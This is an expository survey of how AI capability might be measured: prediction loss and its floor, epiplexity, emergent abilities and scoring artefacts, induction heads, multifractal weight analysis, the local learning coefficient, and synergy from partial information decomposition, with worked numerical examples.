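People wrote most of the text, so a model that predicts it perfectly also predicts human mistakes, even though the formula for loss contains nothing about people. Suppose that 80% of writers complete a certain sentence with the right answer and 20% with a common wrong one. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 80% and 20% has an average loss of 0.50 nats. A model that puts 99% on the right answer and 1% on the wrong one has a loss of 0.93, although it is a more reliable source of facts. Turing's machine similarly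 had to make mistakes in arithmetic to pass for a person. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a similar warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy.

Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the best reply, which is that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. The internet may contain lists of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote such a list only had to multiply the primes, but a model that reads the product first has to factorise it to predict what comes next. Similarly, a scientist reads the result of an experiment off an instrument, while a model has to work out what the instrument would show. Human ability therefore doesn't limit how good a model can become at predicting text, even though people supply the text.

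But prediction can also be hard for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted the next token of ordinary web text worse than even small versions of GPT-3, which were far less capable than people at most things. Much of the skill is knowing exactly how often a writer will choose "big" over "large", which people have no need to know. So loss is a poor way to compare language models with people, and it fails the check on comparing systems of different build. This matters less when comparing language models with each other, since they all learn by predicting text.

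Testing models on data that no person wrote, such as weather records or bacterial genomes, would remove most of the imitation of people. Chinchilla's success with images and sound suggests that what a model learns from text can carry over to other kinds of data. Researchers would still have to choose which data to use, and they would need new studies to show that low loss on bacterial genomes correlates with general capability.

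### How far down is the floor?

No model can reach a loss of zero on real data. If a file of code contains a randomly generated password, for example, even a very intelligent model can't predict it. OpenAI says it doesn't know the minimum possible loss on its own code, which makes it hard to say how much more capable a model becomes when its loss falls by a given amount. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach this minimum, even as each small drop in loss corresponds to a larger increase in intelligence.

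The table compares two steps of 0.08, one at the start of OpenAI's record and one just past its end. It shows what share of the avoidable loss each would remove if the floor were 0.30 or 0.60, two values invented for the example.

| Step in loss | Floor at 0.30 | Floor at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.99 to 0.91 | 12% | 21% |
| From 0.76 to 0.68 | 17% | 50% |

With the lower floor, the second step is somewhat bigger than the first, and with the higher one it removes half of what was left to learn. Even these shares may not measure ability, because the last predictable details of a codebase could be trivial layout habits or the deepest parts of its logic. METR's result therefore holds for loss, but it doesn't show that intelligence is growing seven times as fast.

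*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) proposes a way to separate the learnable part of data from the noise. It argues that what counts as noise depends on the observer. A short program with a secret starting number can produce a billion digits that no known fast method can distinguish from coin tosses. The digits have very low Kolmogorov complexity because the program is short, but anyone with limited computing power and no access to the starting number can only guess them.

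Finzi and colleagues therefore consider only programs that run within a fixed time limit. Among these, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and the bits needed to encode the data with its help:

total = length of program + length of data encoded with it

The first part of the shortest total is the data's "epiplexity", the structure an observer with that much computing power can learn. The second part is the noise that remains for that observer. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as a longer one. A repeating string of 01s also has almost none, because its rule is short. A large collection of chess games has much more, because predicting good moves takes a long program.

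Nobody can search through all the programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from the way a neural network learns. In the simplest method, they add up the gap between the network's loss on each training token and its final loss. Suppose the loss averages 6 nats per token over the first million tokens, 4 over the second million and 3.2 over the third, and the final loss is 3.0. The excess is 3 + 1 + 0.2 = 4.2 million nats, or about 6 million bits. On coin tosses the loss never falls, so the excess is zero. Finzi and colleagues report that their estimates differ between kinds of data in sensible ways and track how well models trained on the data do on other tasks.

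This answers the complaint that loss mixes structure with noise well, and it explains why the floor can drop when models get more computing power. It helps less with the other objections. A different network or training method can give a different estimate, much as a different reference machine gives a different complexity. Epiplexity is also a property of data relative to a particular kind of learner, so it can help a developer choose what to train on, but it doesn't rank finished models.

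## Can the emergence of capability be seen inside a network as it trains?

Some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly, even though prediction loss falls fairly smoothly during training. Some of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a jump reflects a reorganisation inside the network, researchers might be able to measure that reorganisation directly, without test questions.

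### Ten steps, all of them right

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and say that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models' results. They list 137 abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). A well-known example is adding three-digit numbers, for which Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, quote scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

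Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps come from the researchers' choice of score. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the problems.

| Accuracy on each step | Problems solved |
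|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on each step rises evenly, but the share of problems solved stays close to zero for the first half of the table and then rises sharply. A researcher who saw only the right-hand column could easily conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

The rise in addition scores looks much less dramatic when treated this way. Suppose each answer has three digits and errors in the digits are independent. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The largest model is also more than 13 times the size of the middle one. For each doubling in size, accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points between the first two models and 13 points between the last two, so progress per doubling slowed.

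Schaeffer also produced apparent emergence in a vision model by applying the harsh kind of score. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, which researchers score less harshly.

Harsh scoring can still be right. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so a small gain in accuracy per digit can make a big difference to the person dialling. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) relays a similar point, that a smooth curve can contain an important jump if the model goes from worse than guessing to better. But these jumps depend on what people want from an answer, and needn't match any change inside the network.

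### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Du and colleagues, for instance, still found loss thresholds when they used continuous scores. Much of the other evidence comes from following a single model, so it concerns emergence during training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes.

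The best-studied case is the induction head, a kind of attention head. Attention heads are components of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier B, which is C, and raises the probability that C comes next. This works for any repeated sequence, even one that never occurred in training.

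Olsson and colleagues (2022) looked for this ability by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The difference shows how much the model gains from having more text to refer back to. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that Olsson's team examined 34 models. In all those with more than one layer, the gain rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump.

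Olsson's team also tested whether the heads caused the improvement. An induction head normally relies on another head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model can't form one. The team changed the network's design so that one layer was enough. One-layer models then gained the ability, and deeper models gained it earlier than before.

The jump made only a small bump in overall loss, which averages over many skills. If a model acquires each skill suddenly but at a different time, the average can still fall smoothly. Gradual changes in a model's components can also produce a sudden change in its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads each improved gradually, and their combined effect was a sharp change in what the model could do.

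Other researchers have found stages in training by different methods:

- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of language, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training.
- *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds that models' predictions first reflect how common each word is, and later which words usually follow the previous four. When the influence of word frequency is at its peak, simple statistics explain 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions.
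- *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) finds clear steps in the test loss of transformers trained on an artificial grammar, as they learn its rules in stages.

### Growth during the plateau

A progress measure is a number, calculated from a network's internals, that changes steadily as a mechanism forms. The clearest example comes from networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Such a network soon gets all its practice sums right but does little better than guessing on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new sums rises sharply. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

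Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a fully trained network of this kind uses trigonometric identities to do the sums. In earlier checkpoints, they saw the same mechanism growing gradually throughout the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped once the mechanism was complete, and the memorising parts then disappeared.

The progress measure therefore detected a capability before it showed in the network's answers, without using a human baseline. But it applies to only one mechanism, and the researchers had to understand the trained network before they could define the measure. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has shown the quantitative findings hold for large language models, which train on far more data and make fewer passes over it.

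### Emergence as a shorter description

For Krakauer and colleagues, sudden jumps are not what makes something emergent. In complexity science, a whole has emergent properties when a short description predicts its behaviour without the details of its parts. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without following any single molecule. Nothing has to happen abruptly for this to work. They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

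- The system becomes organised in a new way as it grows.
- It changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes.
- It uses compressed representations.
- It develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- Abilities that it gained on one task help with others.

The clock-arithmetic network arguably meets the third condition, because it replaces a table of memorised sums with a compact method.

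Emergence is harder to identify in a language model than in water. Water molecules are not trained, so any order in their collective behaviour comes from simple interactions. Training adjusts every weight in a language model individually and draws on a vast amount of human knowledge, so a complex ability may only reflect complex input. Krakauer and colleagues would therefore call a capability emergent only if the model succeeds at the task and has formed new, simplified representations that account for the success.

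Krakauer and colleagues set a higher bar for emergent intelligence, which means using simplified representations to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. They associate intelligence with doing "more with less". The inverse square law, for example, describes how gravity weakens with distance, and physicists could adapt it to electric forces and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods but can't turn one into another, so they call it capable but not intelligent.

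They conclude that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence in these models is unproven. They base this partly on Anthropic research that found massive complexity behind a model's responses, even in simple situations.

The distinction is useful because a large collection of special tricks and a few general ideas could produce the same test score. The evidence against emergent intelligence is less convincing. A mechanism that looks complex may have a short description that researchers haven't found. Language models have also solved decades-old mathematical problems since the paper came out, which would be surprising for a mere collection of calculators. The five signs can't settle the matter either, because they are qualitative and include no threshold for how much compression or generalisation is enough.

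### From weights to a spectrum

Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, try to put a number on a network's internal organisation, using only its weights. They take their lead from self-organisation in nature, where a system's parts develop more varied patterns of interaction while the whole becomes more orderly. Their method, NeuroMFA, has five steps:

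1. **Turn weights into distances.** A strong connection puts two neurons close together. Its length is 1 divided by the size of the weight, ignoring the sign, so weights of 0.5 and −0.1 give lengths of 2 and 10. The distance between two neurons is the length of the shortest route plus a penalty, which is 1 for a route with one connection and 32 for a route with two.
2. **Count neighbours.** Around each neuron, count how many others lie within a radius r, and let r grow. The count rises roughly as r to the power D. If doubling the radius doubles the count, D is 1, and if it quadruples the count, D is 2.
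3. **Combine the neurons.** Express each count as a share p of all that neuron's neighbours, raise it to a power q, and add up the results. Changing q changes which neurons dominate. Suppose one neuron has 80% of its neighbours within the radius and another has 20%. With q = 2, the neuron at 80% supplies 94% of the total, and with q = −1, the neuron at 20% supplies 80% of it.
4. **Obtain the spectrum.** For each q, find the slope τ(q) of the logarithm of the total against the logarithm of the radius. Then calculate α, the rate at which τ changes with q, and f(α) = qα − τ(q). Plotting f against α gives a bell-shaped curve called the multifractal spectrum.
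5. **Read off two numbers.** The width w is the largest α minus the smallest, and α₀ is the value of α at the peak.

If every neuron had the same D, α would equal D for every q, and the spectrum would shrink to a single point. A wide spectrum means the surroundings of different neurons grow differently, which the researchers call heterogeneity. They treat a high α₀ as a sign of irregularity, so a fall in α₀ means the network is becoming more orderly.

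The "degree of emergence" combines the two changes:

E = (w(t) / w(0)) × log(α₀(0) / α₀(t))

Here 0 is the start of training, when E is always zero, and t is a later checkpoint. Suppose w has grown from 1.0 to 1.5 and α₀ has fallen from 2.0 to 1.6. Then E = 1.5 × ln(1.25), or about 0.33. If α₀ had instead risen to 2.2, E would be about −0.14, and a wider spectrum would make it more negative.

Large models have too many neurons for a full calculation, so the researchers sample 64 neurons from each layer, repeat this ten times and average the results, which vary little between samples.

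### Does E follow ability?

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to eight models from Pythia, a family of open language models with many published checkpoints. The models had between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights. In those with over 100 million, α₀ fell for roughly the first 35,000 of 143,000 training steps and then levelled off.

E rose with accuracy on two benchmarks, LAMBADA and PIQA. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply a word that depends on the wider context of a passage, and PIQA tests it on everyday physical problems. Accuracy and E both climbed quickly for about 15,000 training steps, then more slowly until about 40,000. Models of all sizes had a low E at step 512, but larger models reached a higher E by step 53,000.

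As with OpenAI's record of loss and ability, the match may exist only because many things were changing over the same period. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) predicts that training can produce large-scale patterns in the weights independently of the data. If so, some of the order that E detects may be largely unrelated to what a model has learned.

In a more demanding test, the researchers made BERT, an older language model, worse by training it further on a mixture of 20% Wikipedia text and 80% random data. E fell along with the model's scores for reading comprehension and inference. This shows that E doesn't simply rise with the amount of training, but the test covered only one model and one severe kind of damage.

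The two smallest Pythia models didn't fit the pattern. In the 14-million-weight model, α₀ rose slightly, which would make E negative, and in the 31-million-weight model it barely fell. The researchers left both out of the later experiments because E is meant to reflect self-organisation and these models showed little of it. But even very small models get much better at predicting text as they train, so a negative E would be evidence that E doesn't track ability. Leaving these models out may have made the results look better than they were.

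Scores on two other benchmarks, WSC and LogiQA, fluctuated during training instead of rising with E. The researchers conclude that these benchmarks are of limited use for assessing the models. They may well be right about WSC, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. A commonly used version has 273 questions, so the score of a model that guesses between two answers will typically vary by about three percentage points by chance. But if the researchers discount LogiQA because its scores don't rise with E, they can't treat LAMBADA's agreement with E as evidence for E, unless they have an independent reason to trust LAMBADA more.

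All these tests also rely on questions written by people. LogiQA's questions, for example, come from China's civil service examination, and the study's other benchmarks include questions from school science exams. The formula for E contains no human data, but the main reason to think E measures ability is that it agrees with these human-written tests.

E is also poorly suited to comparing different systems because it measures change from a network's own starting point. Suppose a second network ends up with the same w and α₀ as the one in the example, 1.5 and 1.6, but started at 1.5 and 1.7. Its E is 0.06, compared with 0.33 for the first network, although both finish with the same structure by this measure. A copy of a fully trained model starts with an E of zero, even though it has all of that model's capabilities.

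The results for other kinds of network show the same weakness. ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, didn't produce a regular bell-shaped spectrum, and the spectrum of the larger ResNet-152 shifted irregularly during training. The researchers suggest that such networks may lack emergent abilities comparable to those of transformers. But both are good at recognising images, so another explanation is that NeuroMFA doesn't suit their design.

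E does worst on the check of whether someone could raise a measure without raising capability. The method ignores the signs of the weights, so if someone reversed the signs of a random half of the weights in a trained language model, the model would produce gibberish but every distance, and therefore E, would stay the same.

### What a model keeps from a simple automaton

Researchers can also examine what is inside a network by freezing it and testing how useful it is for a new task. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, did this with copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained each copy to predict the row one or five steps ahead in a single cellular automaton, like those in CellARC but with only two colours and one neighbour on each side.

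There are 256 such rules. Some soon make every cell the same, others produce repeating or random-looking patterns, and a few produce intricate patterns between order and randomness. The researchers graded each rule mainly by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the different substrings in the data the rule generates.

They then froze the inner layers of each model and trained only its input and output layers on new tasks. Any difference between models on these tasks therefore had to come from what the frozen layers had learned from the automaton. For most tasks, they measured how quickly each model reached a set accuracy.

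| New task | What they measured | Correlation with the rule's complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles in which shapes change colour | Speed of learning | 0.73 |
| Grid puzzles in which shapes also turn and move | Speed of learning | 0.39 |
| Predicting moves in strong players' chess games | Final accuracy | 0.44 |
| Predicting the best moves in Nim, a mathematical game | Speed of learning | 0.63 |

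Training on more complex rules generally left a model better prepared. When the researchers shuffled the order of the rows in the training data, models learned the easier puzzles much more slowly. The models therefore needed to learn how one row led to another, not just see complicated-looking rows.

The paper's title refers to the idea that the best training data lie between order and chaos. The evidence for this idea is thinner. Some chaotic rules did lead to poor results on the harder puzzles and chess, as the idea predicts. But the correlations are positive overall, and a correlation of 0.39 leaves about 85% of the variation unexplained.

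The models trained on complex rules used earlier rows, although a model needs only the current row to predict the next one. This finding fits poorly with the view that intelligence means doing more with less, because Zhang, Patel and colleagues suspect that the needlessly complicated solution helped the models with other tasks. If they are right, the shortest solution to one problem isn't always the best preparation for another.

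A later study indicates that training on automata can also help a model learn language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained models on automata and then on ordinary text. Compared with skipping the first stage, this lowered perplexity by up to 8.6% for a model with 400 million weights and 5.8% for one with 3 billion. Automata also worked better than other text in the first stage.

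These experiments show that a network can learn reusable structure from data with no human content. Lempel–Ziv complexity measures the training data, not the network, so the researchers still had to test a model on puzzles and games that people had chosen to find out how much it had learned.

### The shape of the loss surface

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is an intrinsic measure of how sensitive a trained network's loss is to small changes in its weights. The volume of nearby weight settings that raise the loss by no more than ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller, where the exponent λ is the LLC.

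If a network has one weight, w, whose best value is zero, and the loss is w², the permitted values run from −√ε to √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes this range 10 times smaller, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near zero, so the same change in ε makes the range only about 3.2 times smaller, and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

The LLC therefore reflects how many weights matter and how precisely training has to set them. Two networks with the same loss can have very different LLCs, and the one with the lower value is in effect a simpler solution. Useless extra weights raise a network's parameter count but not its LLC. Researchers estimate a real network's LLC by repeatedly nudging its weights at random and recording the loss.

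Barez and colleagues report that in transformers the LLC changes at points in training that coincide with known events, such as the formation of particular structures. Researchers have also calculated it for individual attention heads in a two-layer transformer, and found that heads with the same function had similar curves over training. The method also led them to a previously unknown circuit for recognising common groups of tokens, including groups whose tokens are not next to each other. This is good evidence that the LLC detects something real, because the researchers had not specified what kind of head to look for. But calculating it for individual heads takes a lot of computing power, and researchers have tried this only on toy models.

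Even a perfect estimate of the LLC wouldn't show how capable a network is. A network that had memorised a long list of random answers might need many precisely set weights, and so have a high LLC, without being able to do anything else. Like prediction loss, the LLC depends on which data people choose.

Researchers have so far used the LLC only retrospectively, to find stages in completed training runs and match them to events they already knew about. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has shown it can predict a change before it happens, and that nearly all the evidence for other internal warning signs is retrospective too. One study gives some reason to think that warnings are possible. It found that circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge was on a plateau, shortly before it improved rapidly.

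The survey's main example of forecasting when an ability will emerge relies on behaviour instead. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a particular task, which made the ability to do it appear in less capable models than usual. By measuring how this shift depended on the amount of extra training, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. Someone has to choose the task first, so the method can't be used to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

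## Is intelligence marked by information that the parts hold only jointly?

NeuroMFA and the local learning coefficient describe a network's weights. Other researchers record a network's activity and calculate its synergy, the information that its parts hold together but none holds alone. Some propose that synergy is a mark of intelligence, or at least of genuine emergence.

### A light with two switches

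Suppose a stairwell light has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on when exactly one switch is up. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about whether the light is on, but someone who sees both knows. The light's state is the exclusive-or of two random bits, and the one bit of information the switches carry about it is all synergy.

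Now suppose a rod links the switches so that they always move together, and the light is on when they are up. You can tell from either switch whether the light is on, and seeing the second adds nothing, so the one bit is now all redundancy.

In both cases the pair of switches has one bit of mutual information with the light, so that figure can't distinguish them. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting it into four parts, a method known as partial information decomposition. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y,

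I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

I(X₁;Y) = redundancy + unique₁

I(X₂;Y) = redundancy + unique₂

Unique information is what only one of the sources provides. There are three equations but four unknowns, so researchers need another rule to solve them. A common choice is the minimum rule:

redundancy = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}

The table adds a third light, which is on only when two independent switches are both up. If one switch is down, the light is off, and if that switch is up, the light has an even chance of being on. Each switch alone therefore provides 0.311 bits of information about the light.

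| The light is on when | One switch reveals | Both reveal | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one switch is up | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The linked switches are up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both independent switches are up | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |

### A synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied an extension of this method to open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most of them, the parts were attention heads. In the DeepSeek model, they were "experts", sub-networks that the model switches between. The method has four steps:

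1. **Record the activity.** The model writes a 100-token answer to each of a set of prompts, which range from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue. At each token, the researchers note the size of every head's output as a single number.
2. **Compare two heads.** They calculate how well the two heads' numbers at one token predict both numbers at the next. This information can be redundant, synergistic or unique to either head at the first token, and likewise at the second, which makes 16 combinations. The researchers keep the part that is synergistic both times and the part that is redundant both times.
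3. **Average.** They repeat this for every pair and average the results for each head.
4. **Rank.** They rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

In all the model families, heads or experts in the middle layers had mostly synergistic interactions, while those in the early and late layers had mostly redundant ones. The researchers call the middle region a synergistic core. In checkpoints of Pythia-1B, one of the open models used to test NeuroMFA, the pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually, so it comes from learning and not from the network's design.

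The ranking is limited as a measure of intelligence because it compares heads only with others in the same model, so even an untrained network has a most synergistic quarter of its heads. The researchers also rescaled each model's results to run from 0 to 1, so their curves show where synergy is concentrated but not whether more capable models have more of it.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, which applied the pairwise method to five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models as they solved school mathematics problems. They also tested for abstraction without relying on synergy. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" have no words in common but follow the same rule, ABBA. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise such rules from a layer's output with one set of words, then tested it with another. The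 classifier did best in the middle layers, where the particular words were also harder to recover. This supports the idea that the middle layers do more abstract work, however synergy should be defined.

### Damaging the core and training it

If synergy matters, disrupting synergistic heads should do more harm than disrupting others. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of each model's heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Scores fell much further than when they added noise to randomly chosen heads, and adding noise to redundant heads did the least harm. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads from a Gemma model.

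Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then tried to improve a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by training only half of its heads. They compared the most synergistic half, the most redundant half and a random half, with five training runs each. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the best MATH scores. Its advantage, measured by Hedges' g, was about 5.0 over the redundant half and 1.4 over the random half. With supervised training, in which the model learns from worked solutions, the scores did not differ significantly among the three choices.

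Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If the runs in each group vary by about 0.2 points, a gap of one point gives a g of about 5. A g of 5.0 therefore means the advantage was large compared with the variation between runs, but it may still have been small in practical terms. The estimate of that variation is also rough, because each group had only five runs.

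The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning encourages a model to generalise, which needs synergy, while supervised training encourages it to memorise, which any part of the network can do. This is a reasonable guess, but one model and one subject are not enough to establish it.

These experiments are stronger evidence than the map of the core because the researchers changed the heads and observed the effect. But most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers, and damage to those layers might be especially harmful for some reason other than synergy. Comparing high-synergy and low-synergy heads in the same layer would be a better test.

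Researchers also disagree about how much the middle layers matter. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies in which removing middle layers did little harm, but reply that the tests in those studies may not have required the model to integrate much information.

### A criterion for emergence

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes, meaning information that the parts hold only jointly. They want this criterion to replace loose talk of wholes that are "more than the sum of their parts". The criterion doesn't depend on how researchers score the answers, unlike emergence defined as abilities that appear abruptly with scale. It also applies to groups of AI agents and to people working with AI.

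They describe three tests, which the stairwell can illustrate. Suppose the light is on when exactly one switch is up, and every minute a coin toss decides whether both switches flip or both stay put. Each switch moves unpredictably, but the light never changes.

- **Emergence capacity** is the synergy between two parts' present states about their joint future. Here it is one bit. Seeing both switches reveals whether they will match in a minute's time, and seeing one reveals nothing about their future positions.
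- **The unique information criterion** asks whether some feature of the whole predicts the system's future in a way that the individual parts don't. The state of the light is such a feature.
- **The practical criterion** is easier to calculate. It takes how well a feature V predicts its own future and subtracts what each part predicts about it:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part now; V later)

For the light, Ψ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A positive score indicates synergy, but a negative one is inconclusive. If ten linked switches all matched a light that never changed, Ψ would be 1 − 10 = −9, because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times. This repeated subtraction could hide synergy elsewhere in the system.

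The stairwell passes all three tests, so synergy can't be sufficient for intelligence. Riedl and Rosas don't claim it is, since their criterion is a condition for emergence, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergistic processing is a fundamental property of intelligence.

More synergy doesn't necessarily mean more capability either. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate synergy with an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it, neither of which is useful alone. A programmer could split every signal in a program this way, creating a great deal of synergy without changing what the program can do.

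The study of attention heads also didn't measure everything the criterion requires. Its synergy scores measured information about the heads' own activity at the next token, not about whether the model's answer was right. The experiments with noise and training link synergy to the task, but the scores alone do not. The emergence capacity test has the same limitation.

Riedl and Rosas do make predictions that would count against their approach if they proved wrong. They predict that language models' accuracy falls as a task requires more synergy, even after allowing for how difficult people find it. A well-known example of a question that models get wrong asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, and only someone who combines it with the purpose of the trip will see that the car has to come too. If the first prediction is right, synergy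 could provide a scale of difficulty that doesn't come from human performance. They also predict that grokking coincides with a sudden shift from redundancy to synergy inside the network, and they cite some early support for this.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl had already applied two of the tests to groups of language models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). In the experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

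Agents that all behave alike do badly at this game. If the target is 47 and all ten agents always propose the same number as each other, the total is always a multiple of ten and never 47. Some agents have to adjust their numbers while others keep theirs unchanged.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The first had only the rules of the game, the second also gave every agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The agents' roles became more distinct with each addition, but success rates didn't differ significantly between conditions.

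The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted which groups succeeded (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), but neither did so alone. Groups did better when they had both, and Riedl estimates that each amplified the benefit of the other by 27%. This makes sense for the game, because the agents need to work towards the same target while making different contributions. It also counts against using synergy alone to score a group's capability.

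The evidence is suggestive rather than strong. A p-value of 0.014 is modest for a study with many analyses, and Riedl used only one game. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of the groups individually passed at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. This test's evidence of synergy comes from pooling the groups, and the pooled result is highly significant. Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 also showed synergy and succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the much smaller Llama 8B largely failed.

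### Nineteen definitions of redundancy

All these results depend on a rule for redundancy, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed rules, with no consensus on which is best. The minimum rule has a well-known flaw. Suppose the target is the positions of two independent switches, not the state of a light. Each switch reveals its own position, which is one of the two bits. The rule then gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, although the switches have nothing in common. A more natural result would be one unique bit from each switch.

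The rule goes wrong because it compares the amount of information each source provides without checking whether it is the same information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) criticised Williams and Beer's original rule, which has the same flaw, and proposed an alternative.

But one could also argue that the two switches carry redundant information. The four possible positions could just as well be named A, B, C and D, and then the target no longer has two obvious halves. If the answer is A, the first switch rules out C and D, and the second rules out B and D. Both rule out D, so in a sense they share that information. Researchers who think names shouldn't matter may find this convincing, while those who care about how the target is built probably won't.

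No future definition can satisfy everyone. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that three properties of ordinary mutual information can't all hold once researchers split it into parts:

- No part is negative.
- Renaming the outcomes changes nothing.
- The redundant information about a two-part target equals the redundant information about its first part, plus that about the second part once the first is known.

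Some definitions also fail with more than two sources. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) showed that extending one popular two-source definition in the standard way leads to negative amounts of information.

The disagreement matters less for some conclusions than for others. The three equations for two sources imply that

synergy − redundancy = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)

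The right-hand side contains only ordinary mutual information, so every rule gives the same value for synergy minus redundancy. But the rules can give different amounts of synergy. For the light that needs both switches up, the minimum rule gives 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas get 0.311 bits for the same case with a stricter definition, which counts only what someone could learn about the light without learning anything about either switch alone.

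The equation also means that a rule that overestimates redundancy must overestimate synergy by the same amount. Riedl checked the guessing-game results with the minimum rule and called this conservative because the rule tends to overestimate redundancy, but overestimating synergy as well would make the check lenient. The check is also weaker than it looks, because the main analysis used Williams and Beer's rule, and Liardi and colleagues find that the two rules have very similar mathematical properties. Riedl and Rosas now advise researchers to try a second measure from a different family.

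The synergistic core is less protected from this problem. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues subtract ranks instead of amounts and use only two of the 16 combinations, so a change of rule could reorder the heads. It is also unclear which rule they used. Their methods section gives Williams and Beer's rule, which takes the minimum separately for each outcome of the target and then averages. Riedl and Rosas, however, say that the study used the simpler minimum rule.

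### Two at a time

All the synergy scores for attention heads are computed from pairs of heads, so they can miss information that three or more heads hold only jointly. Suppose a light is on when an odd number of three independent switches are up. The positions of all three determine whether the light is on, but the positions of any two reveal nothing about it. Someone who looked only at pairs would conclude that the switches carried no information about the light.

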